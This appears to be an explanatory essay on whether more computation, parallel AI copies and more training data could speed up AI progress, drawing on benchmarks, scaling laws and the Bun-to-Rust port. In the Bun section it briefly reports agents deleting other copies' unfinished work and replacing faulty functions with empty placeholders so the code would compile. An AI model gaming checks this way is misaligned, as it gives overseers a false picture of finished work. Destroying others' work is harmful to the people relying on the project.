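People improve with more time too, and in 2024 they gained more from it than AI did. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared the two on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on a GPU. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours for a task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

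The agents could produce and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which explains their early lead. They then ran out of ideas that worked, while the experts kept improving. A time budget could include several separate attempts, and only the best one counted, so the comparison does not show how well either side would do with 32 uninterrupted hours.

Those agents used models that are now two years old. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours. Experts would therefore probably now need well over eight hours to overtake AI. But METR's estimate is based on tasks of different lengths, so it provides little evidence of how much a current model gains from extra hours on the same task.

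### Thorstad's argument from linear gains

Thorstad uses diminishing returns to computation as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. His argument goes:

1. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades.
2. On almost any measure of performance, this growth has brought at best linear gains.
3. The measures correspond, at least roughly, to intelligence.
4. So intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, and exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

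The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. He also argues that if intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. He thinks anyone who believes this should explain what it means.

His evidence for the second step comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo rating points in computer chess and 246 in Go. In weather forecasting, the same increase reduced the error in temperatures predicted three days ahead by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. Scores for predictions of protein shapes rose by 6.7 points out of 100, and BP's success rate in exploratory offshore oil drilling rose by 43 percentage points, after an adjustment for the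 growing difficulty of finding oil.

Chess shows why the gains are so small. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million. A computer 100 times as fast can therefore look only two moves further ahead in the same time. Before Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, its designers estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points. Thompson and colleagues found a gain close to that across six decades of programs.

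The other figures are less solid. The protein figure rests on five data points, because hardly any of the roughly 200 publications reported how much computing they had used. The oil figure rests on BP alone, because Thompson and colleagues excluded three other companies for lack of good data. Newer programs also tend to have both faster hardware and better methods, so some of the gains attributed to computing in a simple comparison can come from the methods. Thompson and colleagues mention an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. They reply that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of computing directly, for example by running a weather model for longer than usual. If the comparison does overstate the effect of computing, the true gains would be even smaller, which would support Thorstad's argument.

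But a linear gain can still be large. Between 1957 and 2019, chess programs went from a novice's rating to one far above any person's, while the computing power they used grew about a hundred million times. By 2021 the best program had a rating of 3,547, which was 665 points above the highest any human player had ever reached.

The gain is linear when measured in Elo points but exponential when measured in odds, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means that a player should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, counting a draw as half a point, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies the odds by four, so ten times the computing power gives odds of 4 to 1 in a match with the old program, a hundred times gives 16 to 1, and a thousand times gives about 65 to 1.

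In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by 18, so the odds grew faster than the computation. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports clearly smaller gains for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, so Hex may be a favourable case. Winning 18 times as often as losing does not make a player 18 times as clever, because Elo points and odds measure game results rather than intelligence.

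Thorstad's last step also has a gap, because intelligence could grow more slowly than computing power and still grow exponentially. If intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing power, exponential growth in computing gives only steady gains, as he says. If it rises with the square root, a hundredfold increase in computing makes it ten times as great, so it grows exponentially at half the rate, and computing power does not have to grow faster than exponentially. Thorstad notes that the error of language models falls as a power of the computation, the data and the number of weights, and he counts this against rapid growth because it is less than proportional. It is less than proportional, but a power law is like the square root case, where exponential growth in computing still gives exponential gains.

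He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has improved exponentially. Sinha and colleagues propose the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the task. It then completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to one half and solving for t gives the length H at which the model succeeds half the time:

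H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 50 per cent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy the number of steps rises to 693, and at 99.99 per cent to about 6,900. The first improvement is 0.9 percentage points and the second is 0.09, so a test of single steps would show progress slowing sharply even though the length of task grew tenfold each time. Halving the error rate doubles the length, however low the rate already is.

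Real models break both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on, which shortens the tasks a model can finish. But a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. In practice, task length has still grown exponentially. METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that models can complete were doubling about every seven months when Sinha and colleagues wrote, and have doubled faster since.

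This answers Thorstad's challenge as he stated it, but two of his doubts remain. Training methods and data improved along with computing power over the period METR measured, so its trend does not show how much computing power achieved by itself. Task length is also different from difficulty. Adding 2,000 numbers instead of 100 takes more reliability but no new idea, whereas a six-month research project usually contains some steps that are harder than anything in a one-day task. A model that cannot do those steps cannot complete the project, however reliably it does the others.

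Thorstad also asks why a gain on any such scale should bring an equal gain in the ability to design better AI. Neither chess ratings nor task lengths can settle this. The relevant measure for an intelligence explosion is how much faster AI research goes when the systems doing it have ten times the computation, and nobody yet has data on that covering as wide a range as the data for chess.

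## Running many copies on the same task

Developers who want to spend ten times as much computation on a problem can also run ten copies of a system at once. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so identical copies given the same question soon diverge and can reach different answers. The copies can each attempt the whole problem, which takes no coordination but repeats a lot of work, or they can divide it among themselves.

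### When every copy attempts the whole problem

Suppose that each copy has a probability p of solving a problem, and that the copies succeed or fail independently. One copy fails with probability 1 − p, two copies both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k copies all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.05 and 20 copies, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so at least one succeeds about 64 per cent of the time. Sixty copies would raise that to 95 per cent. A single copy that made 20 attempts in a row and learned nothing from its failures would have the same 64 per cent chance and use the same amount of computation, but it would take longer.

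The formula misleads when p is an average over problems of different difficulty. Suppose a model solves 5 per cent of a 100-problem test in a typical attempt. If it has a 5 per cent chance on every problem, 20 copies will solve about 64 problems between them. If it always solves the same five and no others, 20 copies will solve five. In a third case, every copy makes the same mistake on 60 of the problems and has a 12.5 per cent chance of solving each of the other 40. The average is still 5 per cent, but 20 copies will solve about 37 problems, and no number of copies will solve more than 40.

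*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts improve results, using models that are now old. One test was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in published software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56 per cent at least once. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43 per cent.

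The results also show that a model's chance of success varies greatly between problems. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. If it had had a 0.02 per cent chance on every problem, it would have solved 86 per cent with 10,000 attempts, so its chance on most of them must have been far lower. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training had included less code.

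Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses. When a model has 10,000 tries, a very small improvement in ability is hard to distinguish from luck. On maths problems, Brown and colleagues counted any attempt with the right final answer, even if the reasoning was wrong. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27 per cent to 57 per cent on that measure as the number of tries increased.

For most models and tasks, a simple formula described the share of problems solved, c, after k attempts:

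c ≈ exp(a kᵇ)

Here a and b are numbers fitted to the data. A curve of this form drawn through the two results on SWE-bench Lite gives about 32 per cent after 10 attempts, 50 per cent after 100 and 65 per cent after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly 16 percentage points, so returns diminish much as they do with longer reasoning.

Models in the same family had curves with similar shapes but different starting points, so using a stronger model had about the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a constant. Many attempts by a weak model can therefore be the cheaper choice. Five attempts per fault by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 per cent for $51. But when Brown and colleagues gave a small and a large Llama model the same amount of computation, the small one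 solved more of the maths problems, while the large one was almost always better at competitive programming.

### Picking out the right answer

A correct answer among 10,000 is useful only if someone can find it. For software faults, a computer can run tests on every attempt, but most questions have no such tests. One alternative is to take the most common answer, and another is to train a second model to score the answers and take the highest-scoring one.

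Brown and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt competition maths problems many times. At least one attempt was right on 82.9 per cent of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and on 98.4 per cent with 10,000. They also used voting or a judge to pick one answer per problem. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems with the right answer picked was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

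When copies vote, the most common answer wins, whether or not it is right. Suppose 30 per cent of the copies give the right answer. A vote among many copies will almost always be right if the others scatter over dozens of wrong answers, but almost always wrong if 40 per cent give the same wrong answer. In the second case, a single copy picked at random would do better.

A judge can recognise a rare correct answer that would lose a vote, but only if it is extremely accurate. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right, and the judge always approves right answers but also approves 1 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will approve about 101 answers, of which only one is right. Doubling the number of attempts does not improve this ratio, because it doubles the mistaken approvals as well as the correct ones.

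An automatic checker that makes no mistakes removes this problem, and mathematics comes closest to having one. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. But writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that nobody had put into Lean.

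### Repeated attempts at unsolved problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used Lean to test models on 68 conjectures that were posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős and were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

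Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports further attempts by Astra with larger budgets and various set-ups. Astra settled five conjectures across all its attempts. The table counts only attempts that ran to completion.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1, on sets of numbers whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 74, on colouring networks | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
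| No. 126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548, on trees within networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571, on how many links a network can have | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Making several attempts mattered for conjectures 548 and 571, where two out of three failed. One attempt would have been enough for 74 and 126, and extra copies solved none of the 56 others. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 192 attempts, or about 7 per cent. If its chance had been the same on every conjecture, the 172 attempts on the 56 others should have produced about a dozen successes. Even if each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, all 56 would have stayed unsolved only about 3 per cent of the time. A few more attempts may still have solved some of them, since three failures are weak evidence about any single conjecture.

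All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with a nominal $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra had already disproved conjecture 1 during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it in the score because the attempt was over budget once they corrected an error in their cost metering. The extra attempts therefore added only two conjectures to the three that the benchmark run had resolved. Both solutions cost more than $300, so longer attempts may have mattered as much as additional ones.

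According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. So within about three months, other combinations of model, method and budget had settled twelve conjectures that Astra never settled in Epoch AI's attempts.

### Do copies all make the same mistakes?

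*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that similar models draw on the same range of solutions, so adding more models soon stops helping. It predicts that a company with 10,000 AI workers in a data centre will find it nearly impossible to use them all on one problem. The essay gives this as a reason to doubt a fast takeoff.

A small example fits this view. GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, attempted 48 very hard maths problems twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems each time and eight in all, so it solved four of them both times. If the successes had been spread at random, the two runs would have had less than one solved problem in common on average, and about eleven between them.

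But copies can also find different routes to a solution. After a first look at Astra's repeated solutions, Bloom and Adamczewski thought that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of conjecture 126, while the two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same. They warn that judging whether two proofs really differ is subjective and takes time.

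Copies also have an advantage over additional human researchers, because a hundred copies of the best AI researcher are all equally good. A company will not find a hundred more people as good as its best researcher, and each new recruit is likely to be a little weaker than the last. Equal quality may matter more than variety when the company has a hundred separate problems. But if it has one problem that its best researcher misunderstands, it would do better with the weaker but more varied recruits.

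Even copies with enough variety waste effort if nobody coordinates them. Suppose there are 20 plausible approaches to a problem and only one works. If 20 copies each pick an approach at random, the formula above gives a 64 per cent chance that at least one picks correctly. A single copy that works through the list is certain to find the right approach within 20 attempts, because it doesn't try anything twice. It uses no more computation than the group but may take 20 times as long. If somebody assigns a different approach to each copy, the group is certain to succeed in the time of one attempt. Research rarely starts with a complete list, and a copy that sees why one approach failed may be able to rule out five others. The other copies don't benefit from this unless it shares what it learned.

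### When copies divide the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four. They used nine models, from small ones to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six kinds of task. In some teams, the agents worked separately and pooled their results. Other teams had a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or did both. Single agents and teams had the same instructions and tools, and the researchers capped reasoning rounds so that a single agent could use about as many as a whole team combined.

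The table shows the average success rate of a single agent, in per cent, and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | −2% | −15% |
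| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39% | −70% |

The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent, but the results varied very widely. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to look at these sources one after another and covered each in less depth.

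The Minecraft tasks did not split well among agents. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in the right pattern and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third had anything useful to do. The agents used up their limited rounds on messages.

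Kim and colleagues estimate that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still takes as much work. The software repair results fit this, but six kinds of task are too few to be sure. Single agents were also above 45 per cent in Minecraft, so their high success rate and the fixed order of steps could each explain some of the teams' loss there. On office tasks, the best teams did slightly better than single agents, even though single agents already succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

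Even with the same number of rounds, the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, so some of the gain in financial analysis may have come from the extra tokens. Performance in Minecraft fell despite them.

Teams whose members worked separately did worse than every other kind of team in five of the six kinds of task. One of the five was software repair, where they also did worse than a single agent. Brown and colleagues had found large gains from repeated attempts at software repair, but they let every attempt run in full and used the software's own tests to select one that worked. Kim and colleagues gave each agent a fraction of the rounds and then joined the results without a vote or a check, so one agent's mistake could end up in the final answer.

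Anthropic built a team of AI agents for web research, in which a lead agent plans the work and passes parts of it to others that search in parallel. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the team did 90.2 per cent better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent in the company's internal tests, where another language model judged the results. Such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The team and the single agent don't appear to have had the same number of tokens, so the result doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with as many as the team. It does suggest that, because web research divides easily, a team can make use of tokens that a single agent might struggle to use well.

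### The port of Bun to Rust

Much larger groups can work together when the task divides into thousands of parts. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code in 1,448 files. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner, who created Bun, thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Nobody tested that estimate, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Willison (2026) found independent signs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already uses the Rust version.

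Before dividing the work among copies of Claude, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude recorded the results in a guide for all the copies. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made the corrections. Sumner and Claude tried this on three files before starting on the rest. Sumner kept the old program's design, so the copies could translate most files without having to agree on anything new.

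The copies still got in one another's way. Within two minutes of the full start, some were running commands that set aside or deleted other copies' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies among four working folders. Parts of the program also depended on one another in circles, and untangling them produced about 16,000 errors, which the copies sorted by component and fixed in parallel. When Sumner told them to make every component compile, or translate into a runnable program, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions so that the reviewers would reject such workarounds.

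Bun's existing tests made it possible to detect failures at this scale. They contained over a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was down to 23, and Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Users later found 19 new faults that the tests had missed, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive, so the file never reached the list. A copy that reads the two lines as equivalent may well write the fault, and its reviewers may well miss it because they run the same model.

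Although the reviewers and writers were all copies of one model, the reviewers caught many faults that the writers had missed. Sumner gave each reviewer only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and told it to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer found that the program would release memory while another part was still using it, then release it again. Giving copies different instructions and information can therefore make them disagree in useful ways. Sumner did not test how many more faults reviewers from a different model would have found.

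The copies wrote 690 million tokens in all, or about 680 for every line in the final change. Writing a line of code takes far fewer tokens than that, and the rest went on reasoning, reviews and rewriting. At 91 tokens a second, the speed measured for Claude Fable 5, a single copy would have needed 88 days to write that many tokens. By this rough estimate, the parallel work was about eight times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because a single copy would also have had to read code and wait for tests, or lower, because it might have needed fewer reviews and explanations.

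### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He argued that newcomers need training, which takes up the time of people who already know the project, and that everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Some work also has to happen in a fixed order, however many people are available.

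Communication grows quickly because n people can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and 64 people form 2,016. Suppose that a job takes one person W days, that a team can divide it equally, and that each member has to spend c days keeping up with each of the others. The team then needs

W/n + c(n − 1) days

If W is 100 and c is one day, ten people finish in 19 days. Twenty people need 24 days, and a hundred need 100, as long as one person working alone. The best team size is √(W/c), which is ten here. If keeping up with a colleague took a hundredth of a day, the best team would have a hundred members and finish in about two days.

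AI teams show a similar pattern. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents worked together to build web applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight members, but more in larger teams, and the total kept rising. Token use does not show which team finished soonest or built the best application.

Identical copies of an AI need much less training than human newcomers to a project. A new copy has all the general skills of the others from the start, and it can read a guide in seconds. If developers copy an agent in the middle of a project, along with the text in its context window, the new agent also starts with everything the original has learned on the project. Developers still have to pay for all that reading, although rereading text that the system has already processed and stored is cheap. During the port of Bun, the copies read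 72 billion tokens of such stored text, about a hundred times as much as they wrote.

Copies also begin to differ as soon as they work on different things. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which agents' understanding of their shared task overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions. An agent has to summarise what it has learned in a message to the others, and it may leave out something they need. Current agents mostly send one another text, as people do, whereas Good expected machines to communicate well enough to act as one. Agents read and write text much faster than people, which lowers c but not to zero.

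Having 64 agents report to one coordinator instead of to one another can reduce communication further, from 2,016 channels to 64, but the coordinator can then become the bottleneck. Interconnects points out that a researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, that only some people get more out of 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. It argues that AI managers will soon meet the same limit. Sumner avoided this limit because the compiler and the tests produced the list of tasks for him. Someone trying to find out why a new training method fails has no such list, and deciding what to try next may be most of the work.

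Some steps have to be done in order, and this affects copies as much as people. In the Minecraft tasks, teams of agents did worse than a single agent, even though the agents needed no training and could exchange messages almost instantly. Growth models often allow for this by assuming that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, and some cap how many can usefully work at once.

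## What access to more data adds

All copies of a model start with the same weights, so a thousand copies initially contain no more information than one. A model can get new information in three ways. Its developers can train it on more text, which changes its weights. It can look something up while it works, which adds text to its context window without changing the weights. Or many copies can act in software or in the physical world, and the developers can train the next version on the combined records of their actions and the results.

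### What doubling the training data does

During training, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, but the loss can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

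L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, the second term comes from the model's limited size, and the third comes from its limited data. Because the terms add, more data can shrink the third but not the second. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers with more computation should increase N and D at the same rate. They followed this rule when they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per weight.

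Doubling D divides the data term by 2^β, so the benefit depends on the exponent β, and the published value was wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from the coloured dots in a published graph and found that the published formula fitted them badly because the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early. Its refit gave a higher β, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which refits 217 of the results, gives a higher one still. The table applies each fit to 1.4 trillion tokens.

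| Fit | β | Share of data term removed by doubling D | Data term before doubling | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.285 | 18% | 0.142 | 0.025 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 22% | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.459 | 27% | 0.038 | 0.010 |

The corrections make the data term smaller, so doubling Chinchilla's data lowers the loss by less, even though each doubling removes a larger share of that term. On the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling the data would lower the loss from 1.974 to 1.957 and raise the typical probability that the model gives to the right token from 13.9 to 14.1 per cent. Even unlimited data would raise that probability only to 15 per cent. Small changes in loss can accompany noticeable changes in what a model can do, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities will improve.

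The fitted curve is also a poor guide far outside the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the computation needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, partly because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the constants barely change under three different ways of counting a model's weights.

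### Running short of text

Developers' computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. In 2024 Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human writing at roughly 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that leading models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, so these models train on at least 50,000 times as much.

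The scaling law suggests that making models larger won't close the gap with people, although larger models learn more from each token and some people expect this to be enough. If Chinchilla had infinitely many weights, its model term of about 0.08 would fall to zero, so its data term could rise by that amount without raising the loss. On the corrected fit, the model would then need about a seventh of the data. The essay puts the saving at roughly a factor of ten and concludes that people are on a different curve. But part of the gap may come from how people learn. A reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* comments that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in its main training mostly gets text that others wrote for other purposes.

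Developers can also train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes through a text were almost as good as new text, and that further passes helped less and less. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the formula. A model overfits when it memorises peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Past a certain number of passes, repetition does harm, and the computation is better used on a larger model, although larger models also overfit sooner. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, cut overfitting by about 70 per cent. According to *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, repetition is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and in practice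 the problems start after about two passes.

When computation is plentiful, developers can train several models on the same text and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined ensembling with strong weight decay on 200 million tokens, about as many as a person encounters by adulthood. This matched the result expected from the usual method with about five times as much text. A smaller model trained to imitate the ensemble kept most of the gain. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also uses ensembles, but mentions doubts about whether they are the best use of a given amount of computation. Computation can therefore replace some data, but a factor of five is small compared with 50,000.

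Another option is synthetic data, which is training text written by models. It helps most when a source other than the model being trained adds information, such as a stronger teacher model. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But imitation passes on abilities the teacher already has.

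Training against a checker, as developers do with reasoning models, can produce new training examples. The few correct solutions among a thousand attempts are better than what the model usually writes, so it can learn from them. AlphaZero became far better at chess than any person this way, without seeing any human games. Where no reliable checker exists, mistakes can get into the training text and build up. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that successive generations of models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose rare patterns. Later experiments largely avoided this loss by keeping the original human text in the training data.

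### Looking things up

Letting a model look things up clearly improves its recall. In December 2021 DeepMind announced RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion weights that could retrieve text from a database of 2 trillion tokens. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which had roughly 25 times as many weights. A later analysis found that most of the gain came from passages in the database that overlapped with the test text, so the model was largely copying.

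Models have more trouble reasoning about what they find. In the 2025 NoLiMa test, researchers hid a sentence in a long text, such as one saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and then asked which character had been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no useful words, so a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99 per cent with short texts to 70 per cent with texts of 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their accuracy. Newer models handle long texts better, but a large context window alone does not guarantee that a model will connect two pieces of information in it.

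*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that long context windows used to need too much memory. A 2019 method made them practical but lowered quality, and later methods recovered most of the loss.

In one case, a model did seem to gain a new ability from material it was given in its prompt. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues ran similar tests on which parts of a grammar book help and found that almost all the benefit came from the translated examples rather than the explanations of grammar.

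### Pooling experience

Copies of an AI system can share what they learn, because developers can train one set of weights on records from all the copies and then give the result to every copy. People each have to learn a skill like driving for themselves. In 2016 researchers at Google had up to 14 robot arms practise picking up objects for two months. They used all of the arms' attempts, more than 800,000, to train a single network that controlled every arm.

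Reasoning models also learn from pooled practice, because their training draws on many copies' attempts at the same task. *The data black hole at the center of AI* contrasts the hundreds or thousands of attempts a model makes at each task with the one or two a student makes at a textbook problem. Such training can still be worth the cost, because developers pay for it once and the model then uses what it learned in billions of sessions.

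Developers buy practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) takes this as evidence that AI systems do not yet learn as people do. He argues that developers would hardly need these environments if a system that could learn on the job like a new employee were close.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes having 1,000 people in each occupation record their screens and wear cameras, which would give AI companies about 300 years' worth of experience of that occupation within four months. The main obstacle may be that employers refuse. Many see their data as the source of their advantage, and AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought expects many employers to agree if the price is high enough,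 or if the AI company trains a model that only they can use. But training a separate model for each employer would lose much of the benefit of pooling their data.

Those 300 years would also include no project longer than four months. A thousand recordings could show many ways to start a job, but not how a decision turned out more than four months later.

### The "read everything" puzzle

Since 2023 Patel has asked AI researchers why language models, which have absorbed most of what people have written, had not connected two known facts to make a discovery. He suggested that a moderately clever person who remembered that much would keep noticing such connections.

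In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed one such connection between two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group described how fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other described sluggish blood flow in Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which fingers and toes go cold and numb. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later found some benefit.

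One explanation for the puzzle is that a model cannot freely combine the facts in its weights. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Models easily reverse such a fact when it is stated in the context window. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues trained models on pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in separate documents. The models failed to combine the facts when they had to answer immediately, but often succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step. To do that, however, a model has to find the right step without being told which of the millions of facts it has learned belong together.

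The number of possible connections is another obstacle. Ten million papers form about 50 trillion pairs, nearly all of them useless. Swanson had to recognise a promising pair, and doctors then had to try the treatment. A model might have suggested the same idea without anyone knowing it was worth testing.

Mathematics is the best place to look for such discoveries, because a proof needs no laboratory. GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten Erdős problems, which Bloom's catalogue listed as open because he did not know about the papers. Finding them was useful, but other people had made the discoveries. When an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved the problems, Bloom called this a misrepresentation.

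The results of 2026 are harder to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for Epoch AI's test, and another OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture using a deep result that mathematicians already knew. The second case looks like the kind of connection Patel had in mind. But GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of mathematics and made no comparable discoveries, so that data was not enough. The biggest changes since GPT-4 were the training in long reasoning and the amount of computation models can use on an answer. Newer models were also trained on more mathematics, so their successes don't show how much each change contributed.

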